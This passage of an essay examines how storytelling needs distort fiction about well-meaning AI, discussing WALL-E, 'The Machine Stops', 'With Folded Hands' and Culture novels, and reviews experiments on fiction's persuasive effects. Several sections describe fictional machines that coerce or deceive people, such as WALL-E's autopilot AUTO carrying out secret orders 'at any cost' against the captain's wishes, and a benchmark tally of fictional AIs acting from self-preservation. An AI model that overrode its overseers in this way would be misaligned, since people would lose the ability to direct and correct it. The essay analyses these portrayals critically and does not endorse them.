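If the filter works as these writers describe, fiction about AI should lean heavily towards trouble. Most people who have seen a few of the films would say it does, but good figures are hard to find.

In the best-known survey, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI. They sorted what they found into four hopes and four parallel fears, with control separating each hope from its fear.

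| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the AI turns against us |

The middle two rows describe the stories of decay quite well. The Axiom offers ease, and its passengers have become obsolete. Forster's Vashti gets whatever she wants by pressing buttons, and is reluctant even to visit her son. In both cases the hope turns into the fear, so a writer who starts from the hope already has a plot. But the scheme pairs every hope with one fear by design, so it can't show whether fearful works outnumber hopeful ones. It also mixes stories with non-fiction.

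In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall the key decisions that AIs and robots make in 824 works, most of them science fiction. What the machines did matched human judgements of what they should have done only 21.2% of the time, when random answers would have matched about half the time. This figure doesn't measure the share of fictional AIs that behave well, because it comes from only 51 questions about six works, among them *The Terminator*, *2001* and *WALL-E*. At most it shows that the machines in a handful of famous works behave badly. One of the six, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, isn't fiction, and the figure counts only answers on which all three human judges agreed.

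A broader result in the same paper may be more relevant to kind machines. The model labelled the reasons for bad decisions across 13,058 moments in 783 works. The most common label was "misinterpretation of directives", at 14.8%, followed by "utilitarian calculation" at 14.6%. "Self preservation" came to 5.1% and "lacks empathy" to 0.5%. If these labels are roughly right, machines in science fiction more often do harm while trying to follow their instructions than while fighting for their lives. However, the labels come from the model's memory of the plots, which is unreliable. Sermanet and colleagues report that it got Skynet's motive in *The Terminator* wrong.

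Films with likeable AIs also contain trouble. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a study which found that AI is evil in films about a threat, good in films about liberation, and more ambivalent in films about relationships. Romances and parent-child bonds between humans and AIs fail after a while. Friendships do better, but they tend to begin with the human rejecting the machine before a shared mission brings the two together.

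None of these counts measures what matters most for the decay claim, which is the share of stories about well-meaning machines running most things that show people growing weak. Counting villains won't help, because *WALL-E* has both a robot villain and a robot hero, and neither is to blame for the passengers' decline. For now, the case that the narrative filter distorts pictures of benevolent AI rests on what writers say about their own work. Their accounts are good evidence that the pressure exists, but we can't judge its strength well from them.

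### A future with no stories in it

If writers need trouble to tell a story, the trouble in their imagined futures is weak evidence about the real one. Yudkowsky saw that this need might instead be a reason to doubt that a future without trouble would be good.

When he was younger, he thought of a good AI as a safe genie that people could use to wish away their problems. He noticed that nobody could set a story in such a world, but he thought this was a problem only for novelists. Later he decided that even a safe genie was a bad idea, and it struck him that he could have learned this from the lack of stories. The thought "I can't think of a single story I'd want to read about this" might have led him to the reason he wouldn't want to live there.

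This is a serious reply, and Banks's account of the Culture supports it. He is the most famous defender of life among kind machines, yet he agreed that something would be missing from it. He believed that people hate to feel useless as well as exploited, and he thought the Culture's citizens, who have everything, would find mere enjoyment slightly empty. They need the good works of Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations, to feel useful, if only vicariously. In an appendix to his first Culture novel, he calls the urge not to feel useless the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself.

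He had another reason to think so, because Contact also supplied his plots. When a novelist and his imaginary citizens need the same thing, it's hard to know which need came first.

Yudkowsky thinks Banks left a bigger gap than this. In *31 Laws of Fun* he argues that vastly superior minds take away a human character's place as the protagonist, which is undesirable in fiction and probably in life. He would keep such minds well away from human activities, and he thinks a good future should make its inhabitants stronger over time. Banks was less worried, and told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, though they know that almost any Mind could do it better. Chess supports Banks's view, since people still play each other after decades of losing to computers.

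Failing to think of a story set in a future is a useful sign that the future is bad only if bad futures lack stories more often than good ones do, and Yudkowsky's remark about assassins suggests that many good lives would make dull novels. Suppose a novelist could find no story in nine out of ten empty futures and six out of ten good ones. Failing to think of a story would then multiply the odds that a future is empty rather than good by only one and a half. These numbers are invented, but they show why the failure is better treated as a reason to look for something missing than as proof that the future is bad. It is also evidence only about whether such a life would be bad, not about the predictions that the *WALL-E* comparison includes.

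### Striving without disaster

The sign would be more useful if we knew better what stories need. Yudkowsky suggests that they may need only striving, not pain or even conflict, and that somebody could perhaps test this. On this view, a story in which everything goes right is unbearable because nobody in it has to try.

He leaves the question open. He also considers that the distaste for easy success may be a pointless bug, which people might one day edit out of their brains along with pain. He prefers what he calls the path of courage, a world with broken legs and broken hearts but "no broken people". People there could still write stories and read ours. He admits that he may prefer this path because it is the smaller change.

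Some kinds of fiction need little conflict. Writers in China, Korea and Japan have long used a four-part form, known in Japanese as kishōtenketsu, that introduces a subject, develops it, makes an unexpected turn and then joins the parts together. A traditional four-line Japanese example introduces a thread merchant's two daughters, gives their ages, jumps to warlords who kill with bows and arrows, and ends by saying that the daughters kill with their eyes. The reader's interest comes from wondering how the warlords relate to the daughters. Many stories that use the form include conflict, but the form doesn't depend on it.

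Ursula K. Le Guin made a more general case in her essay "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction" (1986). She thought the story of the hunter who kills the mammoth had crowded out the story of the people who gathered oats, though the oats fed more people. She saw a novel as more like a bag than a spear, in that it holds things in relation to each other. Conflict may well be one of those things, but she objected to the idea that a story *is* conflict.

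Becky Chambers's short novel *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) comes closest to the subject of kind machines. Its people live well on a small moon, with no villain and no war. Dex, a monk who serves tea and listens to people's troubles, is good at the job but restless, and sets off for a ruined hermitage in the wilderness. There Dex meets Mosscap, a robot who has come to ask what people need. The book won a Hugo Award, so at least some readers evidently enjoyed it.

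Chambers's story fits Yudkowsky's suggestion, because Dex strives a good deal, but it doesn't show people being cared for by machines. In her history the robots became conscious, left the factories and let humans look after themselves, so she never had to work out what people would strive for if the robots had stayed to do everything. Banks did try to work that out. In his first Culture novel, a citizen climbs mountains, falls, and lies in pain for a day, though her civilisation could have carried her to the top. He and Chambers differ on whether such chosen difficulty is enough, or whether people also need to be of real use. Banks thought his citizens would feel empty without having done good works. When Dex confesses to the same feeling, Mosscap can't see why anybody should need a purpose.

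## Why the story needs someone who wakes up and someone to blame

The demand for trouble explains why something goes wrong in most stories about kind machines. Two other parts of the narrative filter explain why one person notices while thousands carry on, and why the damage is so often somebody's fault. A decline-and-rebellion plot usually has an awakening hero, who notices what everyone else accepts and acts on it. It usually also has a legible villain, whose identity and aim the audience can grasp at once. A writer who wants either character has to adjust the rest of the imagined society to fit them.

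### One person awake

A story about one character waking up to a problem needs other characters who haven't noticed it. If half the passengers on the Axiom in WALL-E had been worrying about their health for years, and a committee of them had been writing to Captain McCrea about it, his decision to go home would be a late response to their complaints. To make him a hero, Pixar had to make the other passengers passive, whatever its writers believed real people would do.

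In *Our Favorite Cliché* (2013), the science fiction novelist David Brin asked why films and novels so often portray society as a crowd of fools. His answer starts with the commercial need to keep the hero in danger for ninety minutes of film or 400 pages of a novel. If good police officers arrived after the first scene, they would thank the hero and take over the case, and the danger would end. Writers therefore follow the rule that "Society never works", with the corollary that "Everyone is stupid". Yet Brin points out that any film director in real trouble would dial 911 and expect competent help.

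Brin's simplest example is the group of teenagers in a haunted house who decide to split up. If they linked arms and marched out, the film would need another plot. An example closer to the subject of kind machines is the film *Surrogates*, in which people can act through remote-controlled robot bodies. Brin complains that they use this brilliant invention only to look good.

He thinks most writers aren't trying to be accurate and don't really believe their neighbours are fools. This weakens even the modest evidence Yudkowsky allowed, that a plot is a clue to what its author expects. If a crowd sleeps only because the hero has to stand out, the plot doesn't indicate how many people the author thinks would sleep.

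Brin also blames a habit he calls Suspicion of Authority, which audiences absorb from fiction and mistake for independent judgement. He regards this habit as unusual. Official Soviet science fiction had organisations solve the main problems while individuals helped, and the heroes of traditional myths could ask elders and sages for advice. Even American films from the 1930s to the 1950s showed more solidarity. But Forster published his story in 1909 and Williamson published his in 1947, so a later change in Hollywood can't explain their passive crowds. Brin's other explanation fits these stories better. Readers follow one person's thoughts and want that person to be special, which makes everyone else ordinary by comparison.

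Brin's exceptions show that a story can work without a sleeping crowd, though having one is convenient for the writer. *Apollo 13*, *The Fugitive* and *The Silence of the Lambs* all show institutions working well, and all were hits. In the *Spider-Man* films, ordinary New Yorkers save the hero at some point. Brin says these films work because their writers bothered to find problems that didn't depend on everyone being an idiot.

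### A sliding scale of villains

Brin proposes a way to test his theory. If the needs of an action plot explain this pattern, society should be more competent in stories with more dangerous villains. An ordinary criminal is no match for the police, so the writer has to cut the hero off from them by making the officers corrupt, the telephone dead, or the hero the victim of a frame-up. A stronger villain makes such devices less necessary. The aliens of *Independence Day* are so powerful that the American government and military can be honest and capable without making anyone safe.

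Brin's two explanations can be tested against each other because they lead to different expectations. If writers simply distrust authority, officials should be useless whatever the hero faces, but if writers only need to keep the hero in danger, officials should be more useful when the enemy is more dangerous. Brin gives only one example of a film with the most dangerous kind of enemy, though, and doesn't tally films. Someone would have to rate the villains and the public separately in a few hundred films, preferably without knowing what the ratings were for.

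The three stories fit the scale reasonably well. Williamson's humanoids are about as powerful as an opponent can be, so Sledge can be a brilliant scientist and still lose. AUTO is a steering wheel that one man can switch off by hand, so nearly everyone aboard has to be too passive to try. A few good engineers could repair Forster's failing Machine and end the story, so he gives the city none who understand the whole system. These cases only illustrate how the rule would work, since it is easy to fit three plots to a rule after reading them.

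Brin was mostly writing about thrillers, but his scale has an awkward implication for stories about benevolent AI. A machine that means well and stops when people ask it to is hardly a threat, so it belongs at the very bottom of the scale. A writer who wants it to cause serious trouble must either fill the story with adults too helpless to ask it to stop, or have the machine refuse and become their captor. If Brin is right, we should expect fiction to be most unfair to ordinary people in stories about well-meaning machines.

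### A captor with orders

Enfeeblement as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it has no culprit, only organisations trying to keep up with their rivals. An audience would find it hard to hate a long series of sensible business decisions. A writer can solve this by replacing the process with a character who intends the result.

Pixar's character page describes AUTO as an autopilot in the form of the ship's wheel, cold in manner and apparently dutiful to the captain. A hidden mandate in its programming makes it carry out secret orders "at any cost", whatever happens to the people on board. The filmmakers gave it the voice of Apple's old text-to-speech program. A child can see that AUTO is steering the ship and can tell within seconds that it is unfriendly.

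Yet the passengers declined because they were waited on for seven centuries, not because of AUTO, which obeys an order not to return to Earth. When McCrea switches AUTO off, he removes the obstacle to going home, but the film continues as if he had also dealt with the decline. Andrew Stanton, the film's director, felt that half the audience at an early screening expected the humans to die out after the ending because they couldn't cope with life on Earth. Pixar added an animated sequence to the closing credits to show them managing.

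In his 2008 interviews, Stanton talks at length about the passengers' bodies but hardly mentions the autopilot, AUTO, so his reasons for including it are less well documented. The earlier drafts are more revealing. In one, WALL-E reaches the ship and starts a Spartacus-style robot uprising against the cruel, jelly-like creatures that remain of humanity. In the finished film, the humans are victims and a machine oppresses them.

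Pixar completely changed who was oppressing whom but kept the uprising. This is good evidence that the uprising served the plot rather than expressing a conclusion Pixar had reached about how people behave when machines look after them. A later cut also served the plot. Stanton removed a scene in which AUTO took the plant away and watched old recordings of the clean-up of Earth going wrong, because he wanted the audience to keep wondering why the plant had disappeared. The scene might have made AUTO seem more like a machine with out-of-date information and less like a schemer.

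The other two stories also give their heroes something to struggle against. Kuno has the worms, and Sledge has the humanoids' central brain.

### How the passengers became babies

*WALL-E* began at a lunch in 1994, when Stanton and three colleagues wondered what would happen if humanity left Earth and somebody forgot to turn off the last robot. Stanton thought the robot was the loneliest character he had ever heard of. He later decided that the opposite of loneliness was love, so the film should be a love story, and he worked backwards from that to most of the rest of the film.

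In Groucho's interview *Andrew Stanton* (2008), Stanton says the satire on the corporation Buy n Large "was all reverse engineering". He wanted a lowly janitor who would find clues to human life in the rubbish. That required a lot of rubbish, which people produce by buying too much. He told Creative Loafing, an American weekly, that he liked the endless cubes of garbage because nobody would need them explained. He also had to get everyone off the planet, and CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton* quotes him as wanting the audience to understand why in less than a minute, without dialogue.

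The film's route to dependency, from overconsumption to evacuation to a life of being served, therefore began with Stanton's need to give a lonely robot something to pick up. The route may still be possible, but Stanton chose it because viewers could take it in quickly, which gives a forecaster no reason to prefer it to any other route.

The passengers' bodies went through more versions. An adviser to NASA told Stanton that travellers to Mars would lose bone if their ship didn't simulate gravity correctly, and that some people in the debate had warned they would end up as big blobs. Stanton was delighted, and in an early version he turned the humans into wobbling lumps of Jell-O. Seibold (2026) recounts in *Pixar's Original WALL-E Ending Would Have Echoed Another Sci-Fi Classic* that they had changed so much they didn't know they were human until the end. They also spoke their own language.

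In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on 'Wall-E'* (2008), an interview that Disney supplied, Stanton explains why he dropped the idea that humanity had evolved a new language. It had become a chore and a "burden on the audience's attention". He also dropped the idea of making the humans blobs, because the blobs were bizarre and he didn't want the humans to be off-putting. He made them big babies instead. The musician Peter Gabriel told him about neoteny, the persistence of juvenile features in adults, and Stanton thought it was perfect. Because babies learn to stand up, he could also use the step from infant to toddler as an image of humanity starting again.

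The passengers went from having no bones to being stout people who can stand when they need to. Stanton made this change after thinking about what an audience would put up with, and nothing in his account suggests that he had learned anything new about human bodies. The change also complicates the idea that stories exaggerate to get their point across, because here the need for sympathy made the decay milder. A viewer can't correct for the storytelling by assuming that real people would end up somewhat fitter than the passengers, because the story didn't start with a forecast and exaggerate it.

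There was some science behind the blobs, but it was about gravity. Astronauts lose bone because weightlessness removes the load that the skeleton normally carries, whereas a person sitting in a chair on Earth still has weight. Stanton combined this with a separate idea, that people might never get up if technology made it easy enough not to, and the film presents the chairs and the service as the main cause. The part of the passengers' condition with the best scientific support is therefore more relevant to a voyage to Mars than to life with helpful machines.

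Stanton says he chose everything in *WALL-E* to support one premise, "irrational love defeats life's programming". Two robots fall in love despite their instructions, and this shakes the humans out of routines that keep them from noticing each other. He denied having an environmental or obesity agenda, and told Christianity Today that a message movie was the last thing he would make. A SlashFilm headline from years later, *WALL-E Director Andrew Stanton 'Wasn't Trying To Predict The Future'*, suggests he was still saying much the same.

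Two film critics, Devin Faraci and Jeffrey Wells, questioned his sincerity, according to Patheos' *We are all robots in need of love*. He was promoting an expensive family film and had an obvious reason to keep it out of political arguments. Even if he had more of a message in mind than he admitted, the account of the drafts still shows that the passengers changed shape to suit the audience.

### Williamson's crib and Campbell's ending

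Stanton said he didn't start with a theme and write to it, but Williamson did. He told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he first needed a historical or philosophical idea and then built a narrative that would involve people in it.

Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" immediately after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made many people wonder whether well-intended inventions might have disastrous consequences. The idea came from an unfinished story about an astronaut and his robot. The robot could withstand radiation, extreme temperatures and strong gravity, and Williamson was struck by how inferior the man was. In his notes, he developed this into the theme that a perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive.

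Much later he noticed another source for the story. He had spent his first three years on an isolated ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, and she apparently kept him in a crib his father had built long after he needed to be out crawling on the floor. He felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them, and he believed this had given him a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection". He was certain this feeling had become the story's governing emotion.

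This account is plausible but calls for some care. People remember little from before the age of three. Williamson had also been through two years of psychoanalysis and still called himself a Freudian, and he told McCaffery about the crib in answer to a question about children who rebel against their mothers. Still, a fear that began in a crib can be reasonable. The crib may even be a small real example of well-meant protection doing harm, though an infant, unlike an adult, could not ask to be let out.

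The later novel, *The Humanoids*, shows the narrative filter more directly, because an editor asked for a different ending. Williamson had written "With Folded Hands" without consulting John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, who accepted it and wanted a sequel. Campbell was interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments on psychic powers at Duke University, and suggested that people might use such powers to defeat the humanoids.

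Williamson had intended almost the opposite. He was partly convinced that nothing could ever destroy perfect machines. In his version the humanoids would learn the psychic powers themselves and brainwash everybody, leaving nobody awake. He planned to tell the ending from the viewpoint of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. The ending he published was ambiguous. He collected reviews from about fifty newspapers and found that no two reviewers understood it the same way. Williamson told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, that the original story had made the same point more effectively.

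The rebels' prospects improved between the story and the novel because Campbell, the editor, suggested psychic powers. He seems to have done so partly because he thought such powers might be real, and for a few days Williamson half believed it too. Anyone who cites *The Humanoids* as evidence that people could throw off such a machine is relying on Campbell's enthusiasm for Rhine's work on psychic powers.

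Williamson knew that storytelling pulls a writer away from forecasting. He told McCaffery that most science fiction writers are more like stage magicians than prophets. Once the story is under way, they may choose "the least probable event" because they want something unexpected. He also thought that most sophisticated fiction gets its interest from individuals in conflict with their society. This is close to saying that a serious writer who invents a society run by machines will almost automatically invent somebody who can't stand it. In the earlier *Classic Jack Williamson Interview* (Truesdale, 1976), he said he wanted a story to have "a problem and a solution", and that pure optimism about science wouldn't sell.

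### Forster's answer to Wells

Forster left a much shorter account in the preface to a collection of his stories, where he explained that "The Machine Stops" was a reply to one of H. G. Wells's utopias.

Forster didn't say which of Wells's heavens he meant. Classics of Science Fiction's *When Did E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" Become Science Fiction* (2020) identifies it as *A Modern Utopia*, which Wells serialized in 1904 and 1905, while other readers have proposed his earlier novel *When the Sleeper Wakes*. If it was *A Modern Utopia*, Forster was protesting against the scientific socialism that Wells was promoting.

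Somebody who writes a reply has a reason to leave out whatever the other side got right. Wells had already described the attractions of a well-organised world, so Forster had no need to. Readers now usually see only Forster's half of the argument, because editors often reprint "The Machine Stops" in anthologies, while *A Modern Utopia* is little known among science fiction readers, as Classics of Science Fiction notes. Readers and editors can therefore go on filtering out the hopeful half of an argument long after the writer has finished.

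"With Folded Hands" was also a reply of sorts. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard argues that Williamson was taking a different angle on the well-meaning robots that Isaac Asimov had made familiar in the same magazine. Asimov had set out his laws of robotics there in 1942, with some help from Campbell. Asimov's hopeful stories are at least as famous as Williamson's reply, so hopeful fiction isn't always forgotten the way Wells's was. But Forster and Williamson both started from someone else's rosy fiction and looked for what was wrong with it, rather than independently working out what would happen to people in the care of machines.

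An even simpler explanation for Kuno's escape may be that Forster regularly wrote about people escaping from some kind of prison. According to EBSCO's summary of his short fiction, imprisonment and escape run through all of the stories, including ones with no machines in them, and the characters often escape mentally and geographically at the same time, as Kuno does when he climbs the ventilation shaft. Forster would probably have included an escape in this story too, whatever he thought about technology.

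### What the plots add and leave out

Together, the hero and the villain tend to add four things to an imagined future. Each takes the place of a possibility that a forecaster would want to consider.

| What the plot adds | How it helps the story | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody decays in the same way | The hero stands out | Uneven effects, with some people keeping their skills or gaining new ones |
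| The carer uses force or deceit | The hero can't simply leave | People who use the machines willingly and could stop |
| One machine or group is in control | The hero has something to defeat | Loss with nobody to blame |
| Everything changes at one moment | The story can reach a climax | A carer that gradually steps back and returns tasks to people |

Of the three stories, only *WALL-E* has all four additions in full. Williamson's people are more miserable than feeble, and no turning point saves them. The only sudden change in Forster's city is its collapse. *WALL-E* is also the story people mention most often in discussions of AI.

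Coercion may be the most misleading of the four. Brin describes a typical thriller heroine who hides in a motel while armed men watch the station and the airport. She never thinks of walking to the next town, because that would end the book too early. A story about a benevolent AI future would have the same problem if its characters could opt out. Underhill could send the humanoids back after the free trial, and Kuno could apply to live on the surface and still visit his mother. Both writers therefore make opting out impossible.

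Readers who picture a captor may overlook that a future without one might also be unsafe. If people could leave at any time but never wanted to, they might still forget how to do many things, and someone would then have to decide whether a loss that people freely choose is a harm. That question is harder than whether robots should lock people in, and it rarely comes up in these plots.

Imagining a single controller affects how people think of responding to the danger. Someone with AUTO in mind will want a brave captain and a reliable off switch. Neither would help much if the danger came from competition between organisations, because there would be no single machine to switch off, and a firm that switched off its own might go out of business.

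The most neglected possibility in fiction may be a machine carer that gives people less help as they improve, as a good teacher or physiotherapist does. It might, for example, explain a repair before carrying it out. A rebel would have little to do in such a story. Even the robots in Becky Chambers's novel, who did leave people to look after themselves, had gone long before her story begins.

Writers had reasons to include captors, and to leave out people who keep their skills, whatever they expected to happen. This doesn't show that the added features are unlikely. One system might come to control most things, and it might use force.

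### Worries that came before the plots

Dramatic needs don't explain everything in these stories. Stanton was the least interested of the three in making a point, but he still wanted his passengers to be believable. He told Christianity Today that he had followed the logic of what would happen to people on a perpetual vacation with no real purpose, and he saw them as victims of the system they lived in.

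He also drew on what he saw around him. Arnold quotes him in *Andrew Stanton Remembers When 'Nobody Wanted to Make' Wall-E* as saying that the research on bone loss matched the lethargy he was starting to see in people stuck on their screens at home. The first iPhones appeared about halfway through production, and after using one for a day, he realised that it reminded him of smoking, which he used to do just to pass the time.

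In this later interview the jelly people come before the research, whereas in 2008 he had described the talk about bone loss as the inspiration. If the later version is right, the science confirmed a picture he already liked. He also told Arnold that science fiction is always about what is going to go wrong, because "that's where the drama is". Plausibility seems to have ruled out some futures, and drama seems to have helped him choose among the rest. People on an endless holiday might well grow lazy, but some might equally learn the cello, and a story about them wouldn't have needed a rescue.

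Williamson's worry deserves more weight because it came before the plot. He told Tibbetts that the humanoids were a sort of metaphor for society, which increasingly limits individual freedom as technology takes hold of it. "Yes, the story's about what I think is happening," he said. He still held this considered opinion more than thirty years after writing the story, but it was about the society he already lived in. Someone could fully agree with him about regulations and bureaucracy without concluding anything about whether people would forget how to cook.

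Williamson didn't think individuals were always right either. He told McCaffery that Western societies had exaggerated individual freedom, and that total freedom could be as dangerous as total control. He also didn't want people to give up their machines. He expected them to keep antibiotics, electricity and even atomic power, and he thought attitudes to technology had become unreasonably dark. When Truesdale asked him about fifty years of science fiction, he said he was struck by the loss of faith in technology and the future and hoped to see it reversed. "With Folded Hands" can be read as his warning about helpful machines, but he also thought people couldn't save themselves without machines.

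## What experiments show about fiction and belief

Writers reshape imagined futures to suit a plot, but this distorts people's views of AI only if audiences believe some of what they saw. Yudkowsky was confident that they do, and Bostrom asked his readers to suppose it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested the idea with dozens of stories, most of them about health, prejudice or politics rather than machines.

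### Four routes from a story to a belief

The simplest way fiction can affect belief is through the availability heuristic, which makes a future like the Axiom in *WALL-E* seem likely because it comes to mind first. Fiction can also affect belief through mental simulation, when a person tries to imagine a future from scratch but uses details from the film. They can then easily imagine people declining into a life in hovering chairs, but struggle to imagine a society of contented and capable people beyond the first scene.

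The third route is absorption, which psychologists often call transportation. Someone deep in a story has little attention left for objections. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, describe three versions of this theory. In the first, the more a story absorbs people, the more it changes their beliefs. The second adds identification with a character, so a viewer who identifies with Captain McCrea is less inclined to argue with him. The third concerns realism, and holds that even an openly invented story can absorb people if it is consistent and realistic enough.

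The last route is forgetting where an idea came from. A person may remember the idea that people who sit around for long enough lose their bones, but forget that it came from a cartoon.

These routes would produce different results. If fiction changes beliefs through availability, merely reminding people of a film should change their answers. If it works through absorption, the people most absorbed in the story should change their answers most. If people forget the source, the effect should last beyond the day they saw the film and be hard to prevent, because they no longer know which of their beliefs to distrust.

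### Learning false facts

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories that mentioned facts about the real world, some of them wrong, and soon afterwards took a general knowledge test. Reading a correct fact made people more likely to answer correctly, and reading an error made them more likely to repeat it on the test. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened both effects.

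The readers knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also tended to think they had known the answers before the experiment began. This included wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the stories. A week later, the effect was strongest for facts that had also come up in the first test. Somebody who mentions *WALL-E* in every conversation about AI may be rehearsing the film in a similar way.

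Warning readers that fiction may contain errors does little to stop them from relying on it. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who were warned relied on the stories as much as those who weren't. Making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention for spotting errors, didn't help either. A third experiment reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) note that readers pick up errors even when these contradict well-known facts, and their title, *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, suggests that pointing out the errors can backfire.

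This finding may not extend to films about the future. A general knowledge question has a settled answer, and readers normally have no reason to think a novelist would get it wrong. Nobody thinks of the year 2805, when *WALL-E* is set, as having settled answers. A film about the future is more likely to pass on a background rule, such as that people who never need to do something lose the ability to do it. *WALL-E* treats this as ordinary cause and effect. A viewer could adopt the rule and feel as if they had always known it, but Marsh and colleagues tested facts, not rules about how societies change.

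### The size of the average effect

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined earlier studies of whether a story moves people towards the view it supports. Across 37 tests of beliefs, with 7,376 participants, the correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with its view was 0.17, which means that exposure accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. For attitudes, the correlation was 0.19. Braddock and Dillard also tested whether it mattered that a story was invented, with mixed results.

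A newer analysis of films, television and radio, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), covers 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 participants. In 63 of these, one group got a story and the other got nothing or something unrelated. The table gives the average difference, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread.

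| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Beliefs only | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Measured immediately | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Measured after more than a day | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Field experiments | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |

An effect of 0.32 would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 62% of those who hadn't seen the story. Braddock and Dillard's figure for beliefs is similar and comes to about 0.35 on the same scale. An effect of this size is real, but most people would still believe roughly what they believed before.

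The field figure may be the best guide to ordinary viewing, because people at home can look at their phones or leave the room. It is about a third of the laboratory figure, and its interval includes zero. The studies also covered different topics, so the setting may not explain the whole gap.

The same goes for the two figures on timing. They suggest that effects hardly fade, but the delayed studies weren't repeats of the immediate ones. When researchers followed the same people over time, the effect almost always shrank, though it sometimes lasted more than a year.

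Even these averages may be a little high for present purposes. When a study predicted no direction, Rahmani and colleagues counted its effect as positive whichever way it went, which pushes the average up. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found a correlation of only 0.063. Audio and video had a significant effect in that analysis, but print did not. If that holds outside health, Pixar's films would be more persuasive than Forster's written fiction.

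Stories made purely to entertain persuaded people about as much as those designed to teach. Rahmani and colleagues also found no clear difference between stories and plain messages with the same content, although they had only 14 comparisons. A lecture on enfeeblement might change its listeners' minds about as much as *WALL-E* does, and the film's advantage would be that millions of people chose to watch it.

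### Rebels, executions and aliens

Results vary a lot around the averages, and the study closest to the decline-and-rebellion plot is one of the more striking. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, used *The Hunger Games*, a series about a teenage girl who becomes the symbol of a revolt against a cruel government. In the first of three experiments, 91 adults read a passage and watched scenes from the film, 85 did the same with a similar series, *Divergent*, and 96 saw nothing. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how justifiable various actions would be against a government that people see as unjust.

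Across the three experiments combined, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated armed rebellion at 27 on average, compared with 20 for people who had seen nothing. Ratings of violent protest were also higher, at 27 compared with 21. Ratings of civil disobedience, which most people already accepted, didn't change. In the second experiment, car chases and fights from the *Fast and Furious* series produced no significant increase, which ruled out the idea that any violent film would have the same effect.

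The third experiment compared the film with news reports and footage of real protests in Thailand. Jones and Paris, summarizing their research on Good Authority, a website for political scientists' writing about their work, say that the fiction had an effect and the news had little, though the detailed results are less clear. *The Hunger Games* group rated violent protest seven points higher than the news group did, but only five points higher than people who had seen nothing, and that five-point difference could be chance. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change in only one direction and make it easier to call a result significant.

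These results bear only indirectly on the claim that people would revolt against the machines that care for them, because Jones and Paris asked whether rebellion is *justified*, not whether it would happen. A viewer can cheer when McCrea stands up in *WALL-E* and still expect real passengers to stay in their chairs. If the film works like *The Hunger Games*, it may do more to make people approve of a revolt than to make them predict one. Jones and Paris also found no loss of trust in politicians, so the dystopias did not make viewers generally gloomier about politics.

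Other stories fail to persuade at all. Nera and colleagues recount an experiment in which an episode of the crime series *Law & Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for gay marriage. The researchers who ran it thought the film could add little because Americans were arguing about the issue so much at the time.

Nera and colleagues showed 78 Belgian participants a 44-minute episode of *The X-Files* in which a worldwide elite uses alien technology to seize power. Of these, 37 answered questions about conspiracies after watching and 41 answered before. Those who had already watched it believed in the conspiracies slightly less, though the difference wasn't significant. In a second experiment, with 166 people in Britain, the researchers used a written recap and the episode's last eight minutes, and there was no difference.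 Together, the results were about 20 times as probable if the episode had no effect as if it increased belief in conspiracies.

Nera and colleagues suggest that the episode failed to persuade viewers because the aliens were too implausible, or because it gave no good arguments to a sceptical audience. Under either explanation, *WALL-E* could be more persuasive, since a life spent in chairs is easier to believe in than aliens. They also found that people who already leaned towards conspiracy theories enjoyed the episode more, largely because they found it more plausible and coherent. So if fans of *WALL-E* turn out to be unusually worried about dependency, they may have been worried before they saw the film.

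### Reminders and single words

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, the philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, takes up more of our limited capacity for worry than the evidence warrants. They usefully distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows because of something like an exciting film. However, they don't measure how much worry comes from films.

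In a survey described in Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Half the sample were asked which science fiction films they had seen before they were asked about the weapons, and the other half afterwards. Seeing a list of robot films first had no significant effect overall on people's views of the weapons, although a simple account of availability would predict more hostility. Calling the weapons "killer robots" had no significant effect overall either.

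People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Carpenter and Young conclude that a film influences people who know the genre well. But the study didn't control how much science fiction people had seen, and whatever drew some of them to it may also have made them wary of armed robots. The reminder's effect on them is better evidence, because the two halves of the sample answered the questions in different orders.

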